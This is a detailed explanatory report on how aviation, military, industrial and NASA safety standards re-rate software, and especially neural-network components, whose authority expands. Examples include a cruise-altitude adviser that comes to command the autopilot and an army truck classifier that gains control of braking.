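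This option makes the adviser's level depend on the monitor. If both use the same faulty altitude data or rest on the same mistaken requirement, they may fail together, and the lower level is no longer justified. Nor is it justified if someone later removes or simplifies the monitor.

### Upgrading software that already exists

Once engineers know the required level, they follow the rules in DO-178C, the software standard, for reusing existing software, which it calls previously developed software. If developers modify the code, they must review the updated safety assessment, analyse which other parts of the program the change affects, and verify those parts again. A change can affect more code than was edited, since a new value in one routine may alter the timing or data of another.

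Unmodified software can also move to a new installation. The safety assessment for the new aircraft determines the level and certification basis. If both match the old ones and the function needs no modification, DO-178C requires no additional effort. This saves much repeated work when a supplier sells the same radio for several aircraft. But matching levels do not guarantee that the old requirements suit the new installation, and those reused on Ariane 5 did not suit the new rocket. The system engineers have to check this before the software team relies on the old approval. If the processor is new, the developer must also repeat the tests of how the software and hardware operate together.

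If the new role needs a higher level, the developer must upgrade the development baseline, meaning the requirements, code, reviews and test results from the earlier project. Under DO-178C, the developer compares the old and new failure conditions, keeps the evidence that meets the higher level's objectives, and produces whatever evidence is missing. It describes how it will do this in its plan for certification, which the regulator can review before most of the work begins.

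| Upgrade | Main work that the higher level adds |
|---|---|
| D to C | Detailed requirements for the code; reviews of design and code against them; tests that together run every statement |
| C to B | Tests that take every decision both ways; checks that the design suits its computer and can be verified; independent verification of 13 more objectives |
| B to A | Tests of each condition within a decision; checks of compiled code that has no direct source; independent verification of 12 more objectives |

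Test requirements become stricter as the level rises. Suppose the adviser sends a command if the autopilot is on and the new altitude is clear of traffic. One test with both conditions true runs the statement that sends the command, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the decision comes out false. Level A requires developers to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, those numbers are 11 and 1,024.

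The adviser's level D tests would still be partly useful for an upgrade to level C. They show whether the program meets its broad requirements, and engineers can rerun them to see which statements they execute. If some statements never run, the team has to find the missing test or requirement, or remove the code. The detailed requirements are a bigger problem, because developers don't have to write them at level D. DO-178C allows reverse engineering, in which developers reconstruct missing documents from the finished software. They may then write down what the code does instead of what it should do, so that an old mistake becomes a requirement and passes its tests.

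Developers may also propose using the software's service history, but they must show that the earlier use resembles the new one and that users reported problems reliably. If the software only advised pilots, its history could look better than it should, because pilots who ignored a poor suggestion may not have reported it. The same output sent to an autopilot would have moved the aircraft.

### What has changed since the 737 MAX

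Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 requires the FAA to obtain "safety critical information" from the makers of large airliners, including their system safety assessments. The first category of this information covers any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. That description fits MCAS, and it would fit the adviser once the autopilot followed its advice. The category depends on what a system can do, so a manufacturer cannot avoid disclosure by rating a failure as low severity.

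The act also covers changes made before approval, which is when MCAS grew. A manufacturer must disclose any new information or change that would "materially alter" what it had already told the FAA, and the FAA must set several milestones for reassessing a system during development. In its March 2026 notice, the FAA interprets "materially alter" to include anything that could undermine a certification assumption, such as one about human factors or training. A new estimate of how slowly pilots respond could therefore require disclosure even if the code had not changed.

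The FAA has only partly put these duties into practice. The notice extends an interim policy from November 2023 that does not have the force of law. The FAA proposed a rule that would require the disclosures (Federal Register, 2024) and was still working on it in March 2026. The rule would also cover aircraft already approved, giving their manufacturers 90 days to submit any known information they had not yet disclosed.

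Under the draft of a companion FAA policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, a change that materially alters such information cannot be minor, because the information concerns airworthiness by definition. Aviation Week's *FAA Makes Progress On Required Certification Changes* reports that the FAA finalised the policy in late 2023, and JustHelicopters gives the date as 20 November. The policy closes much of the loophole in which a manufacturer approves an expansion of authority as a minor change, but not all of it, because section 105 excludes supplemental type certificates, which other companies use to modify an aircraft they did not design. If such a company connected the adviser to the autopilot, the ordinary rules on major changes would apply, but these disclosure duties would not.

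The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a binding rule adopted in August 2024, standardises the criteria for assessing an airliner's systems, including flight controls and engines, which previously had separate tests. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the earlier proposal, explained that modern systems are so closely integrated that separate requirements for each could miss a hazard. It also proposed stricter treatment of hidden failures, citing a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in 1991 after an undetected fault combined with a short circuit and deployed a thrust reverser in flight. The reform improves the assessment that engineers repeat after a change, but it does not add new circumstances for repeating it.

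Reform of the tests for significant and substantial changes is less advanced. Section 117 of the act required the FAA to reconsider how it amends type certificates. According to the IAWG, a working group of international aviation authorities, the questions included whether a certificate should become impossible to amend after a fixed time and whether a new flight control system should rule out an amendment. The committee's December 2024 report made 14 recommendations in response. It proposed judging substantial changes by several factors together and examining affected areas repeatedly as a design develops, with attention to the flight deck and human factors.

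The committee published more detailed recommendations in July 2026, in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*. The addendum would define certification assumptions to include a system's behaviour, environment and intended use. Its examples of changes that could invalidate those assumptions include a move from manned to autonomous operation and a reduction in the minimum crew. It also notes that new software alone can change a system's functions. These recommendations would bring the rule closer to covering scope expansion, but the FAA has not adopted them.

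Another part of the proposed definition could narrow the rule. In the committee's 2024 version, assumptions failed if a change either brought new hazards for the aircraft as a whole or made the old method of showing compliance unusable. The 2026 version combines the two conditions, so the hazards must be new or different enough that the old method no longer works. A more powerful automatic function could create a new hazard and still not qualify if familiar simulator tests were enough to examine it. Committee members wanted a clearer test because they thought some people used the current wording as a "wild card" to call changes significant. The international authorities had objected that the 2024 version was ambiguous and possibly too restrictive.

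The authorities and the committee also disagree about which design a change should be compared with. The authorities want to judge substantial changes against a fixed reference design that meets one edition of the rules throughout, which would make it harder for a long series of amendments to go unnoticed. The committee generally opposes using a reference separate from the product a manufacturer is currently changing, though it drafted terms for one in case the FAA goes ahead.

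Recent approvals show that, under the adopted reforms, the FAA has tightened its scrutiny of changes within the existing system of amendments. When it certified the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and human factors. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) describes the larger MAX 10, approved that October, as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 act. Both aircraft received amended type certificates, not new ones.

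### Air traffic systems

Air traffic control follows a different procedure, and in Europe it counts more things as a change. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 covers changes to a provider's "functional system", which consists of its people, procedures and equipment. Suppose a control centre has two controllers watching each sector, with software that warns them of conflicts between aircraft. If the centre assigns only one controller to each sector, it has changed the functional system even though the software is the same, so it must notify the authority and assess the safety of the change.

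The provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria, and documents an argument that the service will meet them and keep meeting them. The authority does not review every argument. In deciding which to review, it must consider how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A companion standard to DO-178C sets a separate scale for software, from assurance level 1, the strictest, to level 6. If the warning software now has to catch conflicts that the second controller used to notice, the assessment can lead to a stricter level.

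The regulation also requires the provider to specify what it will monitor after the change. In the example, the centre could measure how often the remaining controller notices a conflict before the software does. A steady decline would show that the centre was relying on the software more than its safety argument had assumed. A centre that counted only collisions or near misses would discover this growing reliance later.

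### When nobody changes the design

The US procedure for aircraft begins with a change in the type design. If pilots gradually stop checking the adviser's suggestions, nobody has proposed a design change to classify, so the adviser can stay at level D.

The UK's rules are somewhat broader because they also cover changes to approved operating and training data. This includes the master minimum equipment list, which specifies the equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft takes off. The CAA treats a change to the list as major if its safety case requires reassessing hazardous or catastrophic failures, or the extra work that the next failure would give the crew. Allowing flights without a backup can therefore prompt a review even if the design is unchanged. New reductions in required pilot training are also major. But a revision to the flight manual that stays within already certified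 limits is minor, and a change in pilots' habits does not appear in any of these documents.

Other parts of aviation regulation may reveal the problem later. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition in service, it can order a correction, and the manufacturer may have to redesign the system. Operators also run safety management systems to look for hazards and check whether their precautions still work. The FAA's 2024 rule *Safety Management Systems* extended the duty to run these systems to commuter and on-demand airlines, among others. An organisation that finds a hazard must also notify others that could address it, so an airline's concern about unchecked suggestions could reach the manufacturer.

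The airline first has to notice that pilots have stopped checking every altitude the adviser suggests, and its ordinary records may not help much. They could show that pilots accept 99 per cent of the suggestions, but pilots who check every one would also accept nearly all of them if the adviser were good. To tell whether pilots are checking, the airline would need to know how they respond to the few suggestions that are wrong, which it could test by including some in simulator training.

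## What does aviation allow when the changed component was learned from data?

The cruise-altitude adviser is a neural network, so the upgrade route in DO-178C doesn't fit it well. Level C calls for detailed requirements for the code, but a neural network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. An engineer could also meet the level C coverage target and learn almost nothing about the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

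The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects until formal rules exist. It extends development assurance to include "learning assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers must show that their data represent the conditions of use, that the model performs well on data it was not trained on, and that it works under all foreseeable conditions. Unlike DO-178C, EASA's paper also grades how much authority the component has.

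### EASA's scale of authority

EASA divides AI applications into three levels, each with two parts. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not EASA's own.

| AI level | Who decides and who acts | A cruise-altitude tool at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | A person decides and acts, with better information | Displays the wind at each altitude |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | A person decides and acts, with help in choosing | Suggests an altitude |
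| 2A, cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks; a person oversees it and can override it | Changes altitude while the pilot watches |
| 2B, collaboration | As in 2A, but the division of tasks can change during the operation | Handles altitude or speed, as the situation requires |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts; a person safeguards it, perhaps remotely | Changes altitude while someone on the ground monitors it |
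| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts without supervision | Changes altitude with nobody monitoring it |

A system leaves Level 1 when it starts to carry out actions. If the adviser enters a new altitude and flies to it once the pilot presses "confirm", it has moved to Level 2, even though the pilot still makes the decision and a designer might regard the change as a small convenience.

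Not every increase in the tool's role changes its level. Suppose the next version acts unless the pilot objects within ten seconds. The pilot no longer has to agree before it acts, but can still oversee and override it, so the tool stays at 2A. Yet if the pilot is inattentive, this version will proceed, whereas the earlier one would not have acted without the pilot's agreement.

EASA also distinguishes between all the tasks a system may take on, which it calls the allocation scheme, and the tasks it has at a given moment, the allocation pattern. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude may control only speed during cruise, but during the initial climb it may also control flaps, thrust and attitude. Engineers who based the hazard assessment on an ordinary cruise would miss most of what the system could do. Adding a task to the scheme increases the system's authority even if the system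 rarely performs that task.

### How the AI level and the DAL combine

The AI level describes how people and the system divide the work, while the DAL depends on how much harm a failure could cause. A tool that highlights the runway in fog might be only Level 1A, but if it highlighted a runway where there was none, everyone aboard could die. A system that adjusts the cabin lighting unsupervised would be Level 3B and might still have no effect on safety.

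The AI level affects which of EASA's objectives a developer must meet, and the assurance level adjusts them further. Every project needs a full analysis of the application, including its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other work, including learning assurance and the study of how people use the system, varies with both levels.

Expanding a component's scope can therefore change its AI level without changing its DAL, or the reverse. Letting the advisory tool act under supervision raises its AI level and adds objectives on human-AI teaming, whether or not its DAL changes. Using the tool over mountains doesn't change its AI level but may make a wrong suggestion more dangerous, which a developer who tracks only the AI level would miss. Removing the pilot is likely to raise both levels.

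EASA asks developers to write down much of what they would need to detect such changes. They must list the intended users, those users' roles and expected training, the tasks they perform with the system, the division of work, and the operating conditions. An airline that wants to give the tool to less experienced crews can compare those crews with the intended users on the list.

EASA uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" for a more detailed description of them at the level of the learned component. The operational design domain guides the choice of training data and the later monitoring of inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining both domains because EASA gives developers no further guidance. Without a shared method, two developers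 could disagree about whether the same new route lies inside the approved domain.

### The ceiling at level C

EASA's concept paper limits how critical a learned component can be. For supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only components that contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

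One difficult objective requires developers to give a numerical bound on how well the model will perform on new data. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent test cases drawn from its real operating conditions, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. If each case represents one flight hour, supporting the ceiling for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, by testing alone would take about 300,000 cases without an error, and the ceiling for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁷ per hour, would take about 30 million. For ordinary software, development assurance is used instead of such a measurement, but regulators have not yet agreed on an equivalent for learned components at level B.

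The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, are jointly drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first issue also stops at level C for aircraft and covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, according to their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Developers still have to perform a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A or B.

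The two limits differ for air traffic systems, which use numbered assurance levels. The draft standard covers assurance level 3, but EASA's concept paper excludes it. A tool for controllers could therefore meet the industry standard and still be too critical for EASA to accept.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

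In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which would add Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (AI that reasons from explicit knowledge). The consultation ran until 12 August. Covering Level 3 does not itself lift the limit on criticality, since a system can act alone in a job where its failures do little harm.

EASA has also started to turn the guidance into rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

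Those rules will probably still limit how critical an AI system can be, but where the limit will fall is uncertain. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal deliberately limits the criticality of AI systems at first. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training site, says the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and sets assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. If that is right, the new rules might allow a component whose failure is hazardous, which the 2024 concept paper excludes. The article is weak evidence for such an important difference, and EASA can still change the text, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the looser limit.

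For now, a learned component re-rated at B has no accepted route to approval under EASA's 2024 guidance or the draft standard. Ordinary software re-rated at B needs more tests and more independent checking, but the developer of a learned component must limit the component's authority, change the architecture or drop the expansion.

This puts pressure on the hazard assessment, because the choice between "major" and "hazardous" can decide whether the product is possible. Boeing's engineers faced a similar choice over MCAS, between "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Reviewers have good reason to look hardest at learned components rated just below the ceiling.

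### What Collins and the FAA agreed

Collins Aerospace's advisory system, Recommended Cruise Level, is well below that ceiling. Its neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company and the FAA chose the system as a low-criticality trial to work out what evidence a learned component needs without exposing flights to much risk.

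Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain, the training data and how the company had collected and prepared them, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then negotiated how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which it uses to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment.

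The FAA thus approved a means of compliance, which is narrower than approving the product or its use on a particular aircraft. This shows that a regulator and a manufacturer can agree on what evidence to accept for a small network at level D. The trial offers little guidance on what the FAA would accept for a network that acts directly, because here a pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion.

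### If the adviser changed altitude itself

In a hypothetical version that Collins has not proposed, the same network sends its chosen altitude to the autopilot, and the pilot can override it at any time. EASA's scale helps trace what this change would reopen, although it did not govern the FAA's agreement.

The description of the operation would change first. The tool now flies to an altitude instead of suggesting one, so it moves from Level 1B to 2A. The pilot now supervises the tool instead of choosing the altitude, and engineers would have to show that pilots can notice a wrong climb and take over in time.

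The operating domain would need new parameters. Air traffic control may not have cleared an altitude that saves fuel, or another aircraft may be using it. A pilot filters out such suggestions without thinking of them as errors, but the network can't if it has no information about clearances or nearby traffic. The developer could add those inputs and retrain, but would then have a new model. Or conventional software could check each altitude before the autopilot receives it.

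Engineers would then repeat the hazard assessment, adding an uncommanded change of altitude to the list of failures. If the worst effect were major, the network would need level C, which is within the ceiling. The developer would upgrade the conventional code around the network under DO-178C and meet the stricter learning objectives for the network itself. That could mean re-examining how the company collected and labelled its training data. If the records were not detailed enough for level C, retraining on better-documented data might be easier than reconstructing them.

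The performance requirements would also have to change, even if the network did not. Suppose the network recommends an altitude 10,000 feet too high in one case out of 10,000. That case adds only one foot to the average error, so the network could still meet a requirement based on the average. A pilot would dismiss the recommendation as absurd, but an autopilot might try to follow it. The new role therefore needs a requirement on the largest errors, and the original tests may have included too few unusual cases to show that the network meets it.

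Moving the network to the autopilot's computer would mean revisiting more of the earlier work. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, any change to the platform that runs the model requires an impact analysis, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Developers train a network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on limited aircraft hardware, where small differences can alter its output. They must show that the conversion has not degraded the network.

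Collins would presumably also need a new agreement with the FAA, since the existing one concerns an advisory function. If the hazard assessment resulted in level B, Collins would have no accepted standard to base its proposal on.

### Staying below the ceiling

The simplest remedy is to give the network less authority. The developer could let it choose only among altitudes that air traffic control has already cleared, limit the size of each change, or return the final action to the pilot. A numerical limit works only if something outside the network enforces it, because training a model to make small changes does not guarantee that every change will be small. The enforcing software then becomes part of the safety argument and needs a suitable safety-criticality level too.

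A developer could also add an independent monitor. Independence can lower the level that ordinary software needs, but EASA's concept paper rules out any "assurance level reduction" for items inside a learned component. A developer therefore could not use one network to justify a lower level for another in the same component. The rule is less clear about a conventional monitor outside the component. If the rule applies only to items inside, the monitor could carry level B while the network stayed at C. If it also rules out a reduction based on an outside monitor, the network would still need level B, as it would alone, and the ceiling would exclude it. A developer would need EASA to clarify this before choosing the design.

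The engineering case for outside monitors is reasonably strong. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, assessed run-time assurance (safeguards that operate while the system is in use) as one way to reduce risk. It still recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, so adding a monitor does not yet settle whether a learned component can be approved.

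EASA may also relax the required level in some cases. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the proposed third issue, describes a "net safety benefit" that could lower a system's assurance level by one. The developer would have to show that the system made operations safer overall, an EASA board would judge the claim, and the most catastrophic failures would not qualify. A component rated B might then need only C. But its failure would be as harmful as before, and a developer could reasonably ask whether ED-324 applies when the hazard assessment still gives B. The proposal makes sense where an AI tool prevents more accidents than it causes, but that would be hardest to prove for a role the tool has never performed.

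### Changes after approval

EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval. EASA told Halldale that under the new proposal, learning also takes place offline and developers introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. Organisations must choose measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records. In the concept paper, EASA likewise asks for data recording, to monitor safety continuously and to help investigators after an accident.

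Such monitoring could reveal some kinds of scope expansion that involve no design change. If an airline started using the adviser on much longer routes, a log of its inputs would show heavier aircraft and different winds. Engineers could compare the logged values with the operational design domain and reopen the hazard assessment if necessary. But the log would not show whether pilots had stopped checking the adviser's suggestions.

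In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether people can realistically perform their expected role in both normal and abnormal operations, and how organisations detect misuse and data drift after deployment.

The same paper is more concrete about AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without this verification, the organisation should qualify the tool according to the risk. For example, a maintenance company might use software to look for cracks in X-ray images while an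 inspector also examines every image. If the company dropped the inspector's examination to save time, the software would need qualification even though nobody had altered it. The required evidence therefore depends on the human check, which a rule based on design changes would not take into account.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that organisations should reassess AI systems periodically as well as after changes. Periodic reviews could catch a slow growth in reliance. The association also warns against rules that could appear to grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. On that view, the hypothetical altitude controller would be unacceptable whatever its DAL, because it decides and acts. But EASA's framework allows such a system at Level 2 if a person keeps full oversight and the failure is not too severe.

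### The FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to projects, while the FAA prefers to learn from projects first. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, keeps AI within existing certification processes unless they are clearly inadequate. It starts with narrow functions of low criticality, such as advisory tools at level D, and expands as experience grows. It also treats experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as lower-risk ways to gain experience. Its principles include not personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and develop a system.

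The FAA's roadmap doesn't prescribe detailed certification rules, so in principle a company could bring the agency a level B proposal and try to negotiate a means of compliance. EASA has already said it will not accept level B proposals for now. In practice the American route may be no faster, since the FAA wants to begin with low-criticality functions and the committee writing the joint standard has no agreed method for level B. With EASA's written limit, a developer at least knows early that an expansion is unlikely to be approved.

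The FAA also worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process more than the model installed on the aircraft. It wants developers to set requirements for the deployed model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of the data behind it. Developers would then provide evidence that the deployed system meets each requirement.

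This concern matters when a role grows, because a company could follow an excellent process in building an adviser and still have a network that makes rare, extreme errors. Testing the deployed network against the new role's requirements would be a more direct way to find such errors. But tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and good records of the training data help engineers identify missing cases. The draft standard includes performance thresholds and verification of the trained model, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

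Manufacturers that sell in both markets may have to satisfy both regulators. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could make learned components too expensive to develop. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing US-EU safety agreement so that the regulators can recognise each other's findings.

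## Which rating schemes count authority itself?

EASA's AI levels grade how people and a system share the work, but they don't change the DAL. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, combines authority and severity in one rating. Engineers determine how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has, then look up the level in a table. If the software is given more control, its level can rise even though the potential accident is no worse.

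The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) explains why severity and probability are not enough for software. Engineers can often estimate hardware reliability from past failures, but most software has a single application and no comparable history. The standard therefore has them consider how much control the software has over the hardware. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call this a unique feature of the standard.

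In civil aviation, an attentive pilot can make a failure less severe and so lower its rating. The military standard instead rates the severity of the accident itself. A truck running over a soldier is catastrophic whether or not an operator had a chance to stop it. The operator's chance to intervene counts separately, as part of the control category.

### Five degrees of control

The table combines the standard's control categories with its severity scale. The numbers on the right are the software criticality index, where 1 is the strictest.

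| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone to detect an error and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 |
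| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that an operator or another controller must complete, or informs critical decisions; several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4, influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 |

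An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable one person, or cost at least $10 million. This threshold is lower than in aviation, where a catastrophic accident normally involves several deaths. Critical accidents include permanent partial disability, and marginal ones include injuries that make someone miss a day of work. The fourth severity class, negligible, gives an index of 4 for every category except the last.

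The categories depend on more than whether software advises or acts. A warning display belongs in category 2 if an accident will follow unless the operator responds immediately. A "confirm" button alone does not put software in category 3, which also requires redundant sources of safety information and independent safeguards. An operator who sees only the software's own output has no second source to check it against.

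The index determines how much work developers must do.

| Index | Required work | Risk level recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | The same, without the code analysis | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
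| 5 | None | Not applicable |

A programme can go ahead with some of this work unfinished. The programme manager must either pay for the missing work or ask the designated official to accept the recorded risk. For a Serious or High risk, a representative of the people who will use the system must also formally agree. EASA's limit on learned components gives developers no such option. The military approach is more flexible, but it depends heavily on whether the official understands the risk.

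### A classifier that gains control

Suppose an army fits its supply trucks with cameras and an image classifier that looks for people. The hazard is that a truck hits and kills someone, so the severity is catastrophic throughout.

At first a soldier drives and watches the road, and the classifier marks people on a screen as an extra aid. The software is in category 4, with an index of 3. The army then lets the truck drive itself and brake when the classifier detects a person. An independent laser scanner can stop the truck in time if the classifier misses someone. The software is now in category 2 and its index rises to 1, the top of the scale, so the developers must add an analysis of the design and code. Finally, the army removes the scanner. The software moves to category 1, but its index stays at 1 because it can't go any higher.

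An intermediate version that required a soldier to approve each movement and had redundant sensors covering the same hazard would be category 3, with an index of 2. The full sequence of indexes for a catastrophic hazard is therefore 3, 2, 1, 1. If the worst accident were a crushed foot that caused permanent partial disability, the severity would be critical and the index would change at every step, from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1.

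It is reasonable for the index to stop rising once the developers have to do all the work on the list. But an organisation that reviews a system only when its index changes would miss the removal of the last safeguard against a fatal accident. The standard's separate risk assessment, which combines severity with probability, could still reveal the difference. If removing the scanner raised the probability of a fatal collision from "remote" to "occasional", the risk would rise from Serious to High.

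The army could also weaken the safeguard by raising the speed limit, without changing the scanner. Braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a truck travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, and the scanner sees 20 metres ahead. At 15 metres per second the truck needs 22.5 metres, so the scanner can no longer prevent every collision. The higher speed limit gives the classifier more authority, although its software is the same.

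A higher index is also less informative for a learned component than for ordinary software. Going from index 2 to 1 adds only code analysis, which could find a fault in the program that runs the classifier but would reveal little about which people the trained model fails to recognise. To find that out, the developers would need to add tests on images from the new role.

### When the military looks again

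The standard requires the office responsible for a system to keep looking for hazards throughout the system's life. The office must consider changes in users, missions and interfaces as well as in hardware and software, and have procedures to keep its risk managers informed of them. This requirement covers more kinds of scope expansion than the US procedure for civil aircraft, which starts from a design change. The standard also recommends re-evaluating every control category when older software becomes part of a larger system of systems. For instance, if another system starts to act automatically on the truck classifier's output, engineers should reconsider the classifier's category even if nobody has changed the classifier.

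The Pentagon has amended the standard since 2012, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the September 2023 version as current. In *MIL-STD-882E*, Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked the amendment to a plan for reducing civilian harm and reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend writing a new edition, 882F, or replacing the standard with a civilian one.

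### Usage levels in industry

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, grades AI into six usage levels by its relationship to a safety function, such as an emergency stop.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Can it lead to automatic decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, for example in diagnostics | No |
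| B1 | Only in the tools used to develop the system | Yes, through the function that developers build with it |
| B2 | Only in the tools used to develop the system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Not part of the test |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Not part of the test |

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera and a neural network to steer around people, while a separate scanner stops it if it comes too close. The network is at level C because its mistakes make the scanner act more often. If the owner removes the scanner and relies on the network to stop the robot, the network moves to A1. This scale makes the change easy to see, even if the robot could always have caused the same injury.

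TR 5469 then combines the usage level with a technology class. Class I covers AI that developers can build and check under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI that needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and class III covers AI for which they cannot yet identify adequate methods. The network might stay in the same class when it moves from C to A1, but developers would need much stronger evidence for it. The SIL of the safety function separately accounts for the severity of an injury.

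TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements and does not oblige anyone to repeat the grading. ISO and IEC planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

### NASA's duty to update the plan

NASA has an explicit rule for software whose role changes, though it has no separate scale for authority. Its software classes depend on intended use; class A is for human-rated space software, and class E includes research prototypes. NASA's *Transition to a Higher Class*, a handbook page on requirement SWE-021, explains that when a system evolves to meet a higher or lower class, the project manager must update the plans and start changing supplier contracts to match. One of its examples is software that moves from laboratory simulations with a person in the loop to autonomous operation on a robotic spacecraft.

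The project compares the work it did under the old class with the work the new class would have required from the start. It records the risk of each gap and decides whether to repeat work, limit the risk in another way or develop new software. The project manager is responsible for the plan, but a Technical Authority, an official who can approve or reject technical decisions, must approve the transition strategy. A jump from class E to class A involves more senior authorities. Small projects must follow the same rule unless they obtain a waiver.

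NASA's revision history shows that SWE-021 originally covered only moves to a higher class. Revision B added moves to a lower class and changes in safety criticality, but revision C dropped safety criticality, and the current revision D has not restored it. This leaves a possible gap because, as NASA explains elsewhere in the handbook, a program's class and its safety criticality together determine its minimum requirements. If software became safety-critical without changing class, SWE-021 alone would not require the manager to update the plan. NASA has a separate requirement for determining whether software is safety-critical, so a project that repeated that determination could find the change.

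Revision C also added "development" to the phrase "system or subsystem". NASA describes this as a clarification, but someone could read it as excluding a finished system that gains a new role in service.

The handbook's AI guidance, NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and controls on the risk. It also recommends that projects document the limits of the system's authority, set approval steps for AI agents that take actions, and explain whether a safety-critical AI system will act with or without other checks. The guidance thus addresses a learned component's authority, which NASA's software classes do not cover directly.

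### Modified autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals.

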